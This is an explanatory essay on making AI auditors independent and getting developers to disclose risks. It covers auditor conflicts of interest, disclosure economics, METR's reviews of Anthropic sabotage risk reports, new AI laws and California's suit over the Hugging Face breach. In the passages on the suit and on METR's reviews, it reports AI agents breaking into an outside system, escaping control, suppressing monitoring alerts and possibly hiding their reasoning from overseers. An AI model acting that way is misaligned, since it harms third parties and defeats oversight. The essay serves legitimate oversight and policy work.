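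AI also has far fewer companies to audit. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and, in the first year, 42 audit firms, so one bad match made little difference. With five leading developers, a lottery could easily send the weakest auditor to the developer with the most dangerous model, and ranking auditors by accuracy would mostly reflect luck. Each auditor would also spend months learning how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should last longer than a year where learning about a client is expensive.

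Honest reports are unlikely to change a developer's conduct without penalties, since the plants that faced only a letter from the regulator kept polluting.

### Rating agencies and financial auditors

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay, and in most cases the borrower pays for the rating. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of how this affects ratings. Griffin and Tang (2011) compared how two teams at one agency judged the same complex bundles of debt. The internal surveillance team was more accurate than the team closer to the business side, and the gap between their judgments predicted which ratings the agency would later downgrade. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared an agency paid by borrowers with one paid by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the borrower-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

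This evidence is observational, and a borrower that brings an agency a lot of business may also be harder to rate than others. But the pattern matches the one in Gujarat, where random assignment rules out that explanation, so the borrowers' money probably did influence the ratings.

Reforms of rating and auditing have mostly left the client in charge of hiring. A 2008 agreement between New York's attorney general and the rating agencies required payment upfront. An agency paid in advance can't lose that fee by giving a poor rating, though it can still lose the client's future business. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a US law on company accounts, restricted what other services an auditor may sell to a company it audits. Three former heads of the US financial regulator also called for mandatory rotation of auditors, but Congress didn't adopt it. Rotation alone might have achieved little, since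 Gujarat's auditors made up pollution readings even though they were already subject to it.

The larger change in 2002 was that auditors were themselves inspected. The act set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit corporation that decides who may audit public companies, inspects and investigates those auditors, and sets fines. Phillip Lamoreaux's *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (2016) compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States, some of them in countries that kept the board's inspectors out. Auditors open to inspection gave more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Countries that block inspectors may have laxer auditors for other reasons, so the comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment, but it suggests that inspection can make auditors stricter even when their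 clients still hire them.

Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that in every market they knew of, the audited party hired its own auditor. They said that auditors in concentrated markets may have more reason to protect their reputations, and found some sign that accurate auditors could charge more even in Gujarat. But they also said recent American history showed that concentration wasn't enough without oversight. AI evaluation is concentrated too, with a few well-known evaluators doing most of the outside work on the leading models.

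### Auditors who take no fee

METR avoids the most direct conflict of interest by relying on philanthropic funding. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. That policy covers both its incident investigations and its model tests. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement. Anthropic could still review and edit the summary, although METR approved the final text.

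METR acknowledges that it depends on developers in other ways. It needs access to unreleased models, and companies let it use their products without charging for all the computing power. According to NPR, METR has written that these benefits "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies". METR also works from a research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and some people on the project had close personal relationships with them.

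The investigation of the Hugging Face breach shows the effect of this dependence. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that METR and Redwood Research said they had considered the risk that developers might stop inviting outsiders in after serious incidents when making judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting their report. The two organisations stood by their findings and said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed. Still, fear of losing access shaped what they wrote, even though they were unpaid and had a strong record of criticising developers. An auditor that also needed the developer's fee would have more reason to be careful.

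David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and other critics question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR's report in November that Anthropic had publicly understated its acceleration is some evidence against simple favouritism, but a finding that Anthropic disputed would be stronger evidence. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic had invited the review, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of the conclusions matched his own.

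Taking no money from clients also limits what an evaluator can do. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that the field needs a viable business model. A nonprofit that relies on a few donors depends on them as it would on clients, and they may lose interest or have their own views about AI.

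OpenAI's arrangements with outside assessors vary. Stan Ventures reports that it compensates outside testers with funding or subsidised computing and never ties payment to whether the results are positive. That rules out a bonus for a clean report, but OpenAI can still hire someone else next time. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four embedded assessors, for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The newsletter compares Goodfire's role to contract work for OpenAI. The comparison is fair because OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's findings. The work may well make the models safer, but it isn't an independent audit.

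### Accenture's two roles at Anthropic

On 18 September 2026, Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes trying to make models misbehave and testing their safeguards. Anthropic pays for the work directly, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. The arrangement isn't exclusive, and Accenture will do similar work for other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

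Accenture also makes money by helping businesses use Claude. Anthropic (2025) had announced a joint business group the previous December and said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude. If Accenture's evaluators found that Claude was unsafe for some common business use, they would hurt their colleagues' sales. Swapping clients with another evaluator wouldn't necessarily help, because Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic, as Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) notes. NPR found that neither company's press release on the evaluation work addressed the potential conflict.

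There is a reasonable case for choosing Accenture anyway. It can hire and train people much faster than a small nonprofit, it knows how companies use AI in practice, and it could survive losing one client. But financial auditing had firms like this too, and in 2002 the law restricted the other services they could sell to the companies they audited. An internal barrier between Faculty and the sales staff would reduce the pressure on evaluators if their pay and promotion didn't depend on the rest of the business.

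On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers published an open letter on what makes an embedded evaluator "meaningfully independent". More than 200 have since signed, among them Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. The letter's minimum terms are that evaluating organisations should not:

- belong to frontier AI companies or be governed by them
- have other significant commercial business with them
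- accept any payment or other reward that depends on their findings

Accenture seems to fail the second condition, because a business group with 30,000 trained staff is significant. The letter doesn't rule out a flat fee from the developer, so an evaluator could meet all the conditions and still worry about whether the developer will renew its contract.

Anthropic's stated requirements for independence mostly concern who controls the work. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". The company told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserves the right to approve early reports from new ones. Early reports from a paid newcomer with other business at stake most need to be free of that approval, because readers have the least reason to trust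 them. Anthropic says it is funding Accenture directly because the work is urgent, and that in the long term, "funding should come from pooled or government sources".

### Assigning auditors and paying them from a pool

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) drew on audits in other fields to propose, among other arrangements for AI, that an outside body assign auditors from an accredited pool. In practice, the body would first exclude auditors with financial ties to the developer, then draw from those with the right skills, since an auditor that specialises in biological risks couldn't replace one that searches a model's activations. The draw should be public, as with inspection dates, so that nobody can quietly repeat it until it gives them the auditor they prefer.

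A single term of three or four years would give the auditor time to learn the developer's systems. If the term can't be renewed and the developer can't end it early without an outside body's consent, the auditor doesn't need to please the developer to keep the contract. It might still hope for a job or consulting work from the developer afterwards, so the rules need a waiting period before it can accept either.

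A levy on developers could fund the pool. If five companies had combined revenue of $200 billion, a levy of 0.1% would raise $200 million a year, about as much as Anthropic expects to put into the Accenture work annually. Each developer would have to pay regardless of what its auditor found. The weakness is that developers would lobby the body that sets the rate and divides the money, instead of lobbying their auditors. Public funding would end the reliance on the companies' money, but a government that wants its AI industry to grow quickly may cut the budget of an auditor that slows it down. A levy fixed by law is harder to cut on short notice, so it is the better choice for the core budget.

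Whoever runs the pool also has to decide what to reward. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market of private auditors and finds that paying them only when they find violations can backfire. AI companies adjust their behaviour to how hard the auditors look, and the auditors then have little reason to improve their methods. The paper recommends paying auditors by default and withholding the reward when they miss unsafe behaviour they should have caught.

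Suppose a pool pays $2 million for an audit and withholds half for two years. If careful work costs the auditor an extra $200,000, it makes financial sense only if it cuts the chance of losing the withheld $1 million by more than 20 percentage points. The pool therefore has to find a good share of what auditors miss, by planting faults, paying for second audits and reviewing every serious incident. It also has to judge fairly what the auditor could have found with the access it had, or good auditors will refuse the work.

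| Arrangement | Who chooses | Who pays | Main pressure that remains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Renewal, and sales of services built on Claude |
| METR at Anthropic | Both agree | METR's donors | Continued access, and personal ties |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI | No fee, but OpenAI covers computing | Continued access |
| Assigned auditor | An outside body | A levy or the public | Lobbying of the outside body, and jobs afterwards |

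Developers could set up much of the last arrangement without a law, by paying into a fund that an independent board controls. But Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that companies "have all the bargaining power" over evaluators and that only legal mandates would change this. A voluntary fund would also lose income whenever a developer disliked a report and left, so developers should commit their contributions for several years at a time.

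### A small pool of qualified people

Choosing auditors by lottery requires enough candidates to draw from. Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom promotes independent checks on AI companies, estimates there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world. Robin Bloomfield, who worked on nuclear safety before AI, told NPR that anyone with the necessary expertise has probably crossed paths with the people they would be auditing.

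Strict conflict-of-interest rules can leave few or no qualified auditors. If 12 organisations can search a model for hidden objectives, and a rule against any past or personal tie excludes nine, the other three have to cover every developer. It is more sensible to treat ties according to how much they matter. Owning shares in the developer or having a sales partnership with it should disqualify an auditor. For a former employee, a waiting period and public disclosure may be enough. A friend of somebody on the safety team can work on a part of the audit that doesn't involve that team. Under its recent conflict-of-interest policy, METR also weighs the skills a project needs against potential bias.

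Reuters reports that developers have considered barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, to protect trade secrets. This would make the shortage worse. The rule is reasonable for individuals, but if it covered whole organisations, a small evaluator would depend on a single developer for access, and perhaps for income. The evaluator could instead keep separate teams for each developer, as law firms do for rival clients, and use part of any pooled funding to train the extra staff.

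## Getting the developer to disclose what it knows

Even an auditor with no conflicts of interest will find only part of what the developer already knows. The developer has run far more tests than any outsider, and its engineers have watched the model for months. Getting the developer to disclose what it knows takes less work than discovering it all again, but the developer may have something to hide, so outsiders need to be able to tell when it leaves something out.

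### Why silence should look like bad news

Sanford Grossman (*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, 1981) and Paul Milgrom (*Good News and Bad News*, 1981) argued that sellers will often reveal the quality of their products even if no law makes them. If several developers have measured how often their coding agents ignore instructions, the one with the best result publishes it to stand out. Customers then lower their estimate of the silent developers, so the second-best developer also gains by publishing. The same reasoning applies to the third, and so on, until only the worst developer is silent and customers can infer that its result is the worst.

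AI developers do publish a lot voluntarily, but nothing close to everything. The argument depends on several conditions that often fail in AI.

Outsiders can infer bad news from a developer's silence only if they know it has a result. Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) shows that if some firms have nothing to report, a firm with bad news can stay silent and pass for one of them. In its pilot assessment at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR let each company leave silently at any point before approving its non-public information for the report. If a fifth company had started and then left, the public would not have known that it had taken part.

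Publishing also has to do the developer little harm. In Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983), disclosure harms the firm, for example by helping its rivals, so firms with middling results stay silent along with those with the worst. When an AI company withholds a detail about training, readers can't tell whether the detail is valuable, dangerous or embarrassing.

The theory assumes that sellers may be vague or silent but can't lie, which in practice requires somebody to check. It also assumes a suspicious audience. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the second assumption in the laboratory. Players who received no report didn't assume the worst often enough, so players with poor results did well by saying nothing.

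Finally, everyone who sees a result has to agree on whether it is good news. A high score on a hacking test attracts security firms and alarms regulators, so a developer might want to show it to the firms and hide it from the regulators.

The first condition is the easiest to fix. An auditor can publish a list of the tests it expects every developer to run and show which developers have reported a result for each. Readers will notice a blank in that list, even though few would notice the same test missing from a 200-page report.

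### When a duty to disclose discourages looking

A law can require developers to disclose what they find, but such a duty makes information less valuable to the party that has to gather it. Steven Shavell's *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994) analyses this drawback, and Polinsky and Shavell's *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012) applies the analysis to dangerous products. Firms may investigate more when disclosure is voluntary, because they can keep quiet about a bad result.

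Suppose there is a 50% chance that a developer's agents broke into an outside system last year without anyone noticing. Searching the logs would cost $1 million and show for certain whether they did. The developer must report any break-in it finds, and pays $20 million whether it reports the break-in or the regulator discovers it. The regulator discovers 25% of unreported break-ins.

If the developer doesn't search, it expects to pay $2.5 million (50% × 25% × $20 million). If it searches and reports what it finds, it expects to pay $11 million, including the cost of the search, so it is better off not knowing. A developer that finds a break-in by accident also has a reason to hide it, because reporting it costs $20 million and staying silent costs $5 million on average.

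Louis Kaplow and Shavell offer a remedy in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). When violators report themselves, the regulator charges them slightly less than they would expect to pay if they stayed silent, which is just under $5 million here, so they report. Deterrence hardly changes, because a break-in still costs the developer about $5 million. The regulator also no longer has to investigate the companies that came forward.

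That discount is enough for a developer that already knows about a break-in, but it isn't enough to make one look.

| Penalty if reported | Penalty if unreported and discovered | Expected cost of not searching | Expected cost of searching and reporting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $20 million | $20 million | $2.5 million | $11 million |
| $5 million | $20 million | $2.5 million | $3.5 million |
| $5 million | $30 million | $3.75 million | $3.5 million |

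The regulator could instead cut the penalty for reported cases to below $3 million, but that would weaken deterrence. It could also order the search directly, which is probably better when the developer keeps the logs anyway.

American environmental law uses this kind of leniency. Under the EPA's audit policy, a company that finds a violation through its own audit can avoid the punitive part of the fine. It generally has to disclose the violation within 21 days and correct it within 60.

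### METR's first review of an Anthropic risk report

A risk report is a developer's written argument about how dangerous its models are. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a very low but not negligible risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic asked METR to review the argument. Such a review is narrower than an independent assessment, because the reviewer starts from the developer's case and looks for flaws in it.

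METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes about ten weeks of work. METR received the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, sample data from earlier alignment tests, and the evidence behind a decision that Claude Opus 4 had not reached one of the company's danger thresholds.

METR also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist", a list of assumptions to confirm or deny with a short explanation. These included:

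- Training had not silently reduced a dangerous ability.
- Nobody had directly penalised the model for misaligned thoughts in its chain of thought.
- The model had never tried to make test results misleading at any point in training.
- Anthropic was not withholding anything else that researchers would consider essential for judging the model's dangerous abilities.

A checklist like this makes selective disclosure harder, because a company that wrongly confirms it has nothing to report has made a false statement rather than just left out an awkward fact. METR asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, so people who knew better would have seen a false one. METR then asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers. Anthropic invited volunteers, and METR could contact them and other employees privately. By publication, METR had completed only one interview, which revealed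 no substantial inconsistencies.

The most useful result came from following up on Anthropic's initial answer that training put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR attributed the original answer to internal miscommunication. A reviewer who had accepted that answer would have endorsed an unintentionally false claim.

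METR agreed that the risk was low but thought Anthropic was overconfident about some of its evidence. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that recognising a test, or deciding not to mention a misaligned goal, might be simple enough to do without writing anything down. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 and 9. The published disagreements therefore leave out much of the review's effect, because Anthropic had already fixed some of the problems.

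METR considered the general nature and extent of the redactions, whether the stated reasons for them were sound, whether the redactions struck a fair balance with the public's interest, and whether they were relevant to METR's own disagreements. It found them small and reasonable. METR also confirmed that Anthropic had marked each redaction where it occurred, so readers knew that the text had no hidden redactions.

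### The 2026 reviews and the survey of 16 employees

METR repeated the exercise for Claude Opus 4.6 and asked for clarification on more than two dozen points, according to its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). Some answers weakened Anthropic's case. Anthropic told METR that its experiments on covert sabotage had methodological problems, and that a scan for bad incentives in the model's training tasks had failed on 4% of them. Staff had checked the unscanned tasks by hand, which largely settled METR's concern about the scan. The problems with the sabotage experiments made METR somewhat more inclined to expect uncaught errors elsewhere in Anthropic's report.

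METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. This public use is a sensible reason to believe the conclusion, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to release the next model. METR also recommended that Anthropic monitor nearly all of its Claude Code use instead of 10%.

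The clearest example of what a reviewer can add involves a staff survey. Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools, and reported that none thought it could. It relied mainly on these answers to argue that the model couldn't automate AI research.

Anthropic's own system card, however, reported that three people had at first said it was likely and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that they had either meant a different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. METR pointed out that employees may feel pressure to change their answers in such a conversation, especially when the company contacts only those who gave alarming ones.

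In May, METR reviewed another Anthropic report that used the same survey. It learned that one of the five respondents had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. METR (2026) called this a significant issue because Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. A careful outside reader could have found the five original answers in the system card, but not the fact that this respondent never gave a direct answer.

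METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found deeper problems in the survey's design. The lowest probability that employees could choose was "unlikely", defined as anything below 50%, so the result would have looked the same if all 16 had believed there was a 40% chance. Employees also read at the top of the survey that it was one of the main inputs for ruling a danger threshold in or out. METR judged that Anthropic's evidence didn't establish its conclusion, but accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including METR's own tests.

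Anthropic published a further risk report in August. The blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that the report raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" and disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a safety classifier. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) describes other problems, including grading pressure on the chain of thought and unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. Companies seldom volunteer news like this, and Anthropic deserves credit for doing so, but the disclosures also mean that some earlier assurances rested on safeguards that weren't fully working. METR has since reviewed two sections of the August report. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low.

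### What a review can't withstand

METR said after the 2025 review that it had taken many of Anthropic's claims on good faith, and that its practices would not hold up against a developer that tried to game the review. For example, it couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the computing power used in training. A dishonest developer could answer every item on the checklist falsely and choose which files to share, and one employee interview would be unlikely to expose the deception.

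METR's reviews are therefore good evidence about errors, vague arguments and overconfidence, but much weaker evidence about deliberate concealment. More interviews and direct access to records would help, as would penalties for false answers, which METR can't impose.

Anthropic also had the power to veto METR's reviews of March and May 2026. It didn't use the veto, and METR reports only one small redaction, in the March review. The veto was less worrying than it sounds because METR could say publicly, throughout the process, that it was reviewing the report. If the review had then failed to appear, people could have asked Anthropic why and, by Grossman and Milgrom's reasoning, inferred that the findings were unfavourable. The silent exit in the four-company pilot removed this pressure. An auditor that can't get rid of a veto should at least insist on the right to announce that it has started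 its review.

### What the law requires

Developers can end a voluntary review at any time, so legislators have begun to require some disclosures. The table covers rules for the most capable general-purpose models. The most extensive requirements in California and New York apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

| Measure | What the developer must disclose | Who checks | Penalty | Start |
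| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Documentation and serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, and a public summary of training content | AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties 2 August 2025, fines 2 August 2026 |
| EU code of practice | A safety framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, with public summaries where necessary | AI Office, and outside evaluators in most cases | None of its own, because signing is voluntary | July 2025 |
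| California SB 53 | A public safety framework and a public report on each new model. Serious incidents go to the state, normally within 15 days | Attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nothing. They regulate those who perform audits | – | None for declining an audit | Enacted September 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | A public safety framework and model reports. Safety incidents go to the state within 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services, and the attorney general | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027 |
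| White House accord | Nothing specific. Companies pledge internal controls and outside assessment | The outside auditor or evaluator | None | Signed 29 September 2026 |

The code of practice gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act. A company that signs it has to send the AI Office its reasoning about a model's risks, but the public may see only a summary.

SB 53 also covers models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from such use, which the state keeps confidential. When a developer redacts a published document, it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the original for five years. Anthropic followed a similar practice in METR's reviews, and METR found that the label on one of five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report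 was incomplete and that part of another redacted passage could have been public. SB 53 does not require an independent reader to compare the two versions, and without one, nobody outside the company would notice such problems.

A developer can avoid California's two laws on auditors by not hiring one. The White House accord is even weaker because no court can enforce it. ITPro reports that OpenAI linked its agreements with four outside assessors to its commitments under the accord, but OpenAI might well have signed them anyway, since it was already under pressure after its agents breached Hugging Face.

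A federal law could replace much of this. The proposed FRONTIER Act has not become law, and Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which leaked. thezvi describes the draft as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others, and doubts that it would be better than passing nothing because it would override so much state law. Any federal bill that cancels the duty to report incidents to California and New York should create a federal duty at least as strict.

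### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. The state claims that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law, partly by making misleading statements about safety, and that its unsafe testing was a public nuisance. Both claims rest on older areas of law, not on the new disclosure rules. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes the state's view that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". No court has ruled on these allegations.

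Much of the state's case seems to come from OpenAI itself. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta also cites OpenAI's report in October that agents could suppress monitoring alerts, and its later finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. But he argues that the full extent of the violations is unknown because OpenAI has not been transparent.

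Other developers will notice how the state used these disclosures. An OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. If companies that investigated and published less face no suit, their lawyers will have a reason to advise searching fewer logs, which is the problem in the numerical example.

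But the suit isn't a punishment for disclosure alone. Hugging Face announced the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, and the state had subpoenaed OpenAI in October, so OpenAI may not have disclosed the figure of 80 entirely voluntarily. A company also shouldn't escape liability for careless testing by publishing a long report afterwards. Kaplow and Shavell's argument supports a lower penalty for companies that disclose, and the reduction should be smaller when the authorities were about to find out anyway.

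The state seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted one violation per incident, 80 incidents would cost each defendant $200,000. That looks small for a company of OpenAI's size, but the court could count violations differently and reach a far higher figure. The state also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the alleged misconduct, which could matter much more. A judgment or settlement that stated how much OpenAI's own reporting had reduced the penalty would give other developers a reason to report.

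### Whistleblower protection

When a developer discloses selectively, some of its employees usually know what it left out. If they can report it safely, hiding a known problem becomes riskier. In the numerical example, suppose whistleblowers raise the chance of discovering a known but unreported break-in from 25% to 50%. Staying silent then costs the developer $10 million on average instead of $5 million, so the regulator can charge twice as much for a reported break-in and still receive the report.

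SB 53 protects AI company employees who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on their report.

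SB 53's whistleblower protection doesn't cover contractors or employees whose jobs have nothing to do with safety, though California's general whistleblower law protects employees of any kind who report suspected violations of law to the authorities. A larger gap for auditors is that SB 53 doesn't list outside evaluators among the people an employee may safely tell. It protects an engineer who reports a hidden problem to the attorney general, but not for telling METR about the same problem. Employees have good reason to care about the difference, since OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute over contact with outsiders. Legislators could close the gap by adding auditors who work under a contract with the developer to the list.

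Other laws fill in some of the rest:

- New York's general whistleblower law, section 740 of its Labor Law, protects current and former employees who report illegal conduct or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.
- The EU's Whistleblower Directive has explicitly covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It extends to contractors, and even allows disclosure to the press in some cases, such as when the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent.
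- In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud on shareholders. This will become more relevant to AI. Anthropic planned to go public in late November 2026, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

METR asked Anthropic in 2025 whether anyone had blown the whistle about the risk report or the documents behind it. Anthropic said it had received no reports of non-compliance related to sabotage risks. Auditors should routinely ask this question, but a "no" is weak evidence because employees who distrust an internal channel don't use it. An auditor can learn more by asking how many reports of any kind the channel has received. If a company with thousands of staff has received none in two years, employees probably don't trust the channel.

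Whistleblowers also can't report problems that nobody has looked for. Protecting them makes it riskier for a developer to hide a problem it knows about, but gives it no reason to search for problems and may even slightly discourage it from searching. So a law that protects whistleblowers should also require developers to carry out specific searches, such as checking the logs of every agent that had internet access during a hacking test.

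### The case against publishing everything

Some safety information is dangerous to publish. A full account of how a model helped with a biological weapon could help somebody make one, and a list of what a monitor fails to catch could help people evade it. But a developer can describe almost any embarrassing detail as a security risk, so someone outside the company has to read what it withheld.

Trade secrets are a harder case, because the public can have an interest in the same information the company wants to protect. METR's November 2026 investigation found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, based on her reading of the report and Anthropic's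 safety policy, the company seemed to have already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

Outsiders especially need to check whether a company has crossed a line it set for itself, but here they have to rely on METR's judgement. According to ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic has promised a report on where the company stands against its policy. The report would be more convincing if METR, having seen the evidence, could state whether it agreed with each claim.

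The third objection is that legal duties make reports less honest. SB 53 penalises a large developer that doesn't follow its own published framework. This gives the promises some force, but the developer can also reduce its legal risk by promising less. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the AI companies, accuses Anthropic of doing this through a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" that has no binding provisions on internal use. According to thezvi, Amodei defended the document as necessary for flexibility. Calvin and Amodei may both be right, because leaving out binding provisions gives Anthropic more flexibility.

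Suits like California's add to the pressure. If a state can quote a company's safety statements as evidence of deception, the company's lawyers will want those statements to be vague, heavily qualified and long. Anthropic's August report runs to 186 pages. Some of that length is real detail, but few readers will notice a single changed number on page 140. SB 53 reduces the problem a little by exempting good-faith statements about catastrophic risk that were reasonable at the time.

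Regulators could reduce it further by requiring a short standard form alongside the long report. The form would ask for figures and dates, which are harder to make vague than prose. It would cover which tests the developer ran, which it skipped, how many serious alarms its monitors raised, how many it investigated, and what had changed since the last report. Separate boxes for "yes", "no" and "did not answer" would have prevented the miscount in Anthropic's survey. The regulator and the auditor would receive the complete form, and the public version would show a labelled gap wherever the developer had removed an answer.
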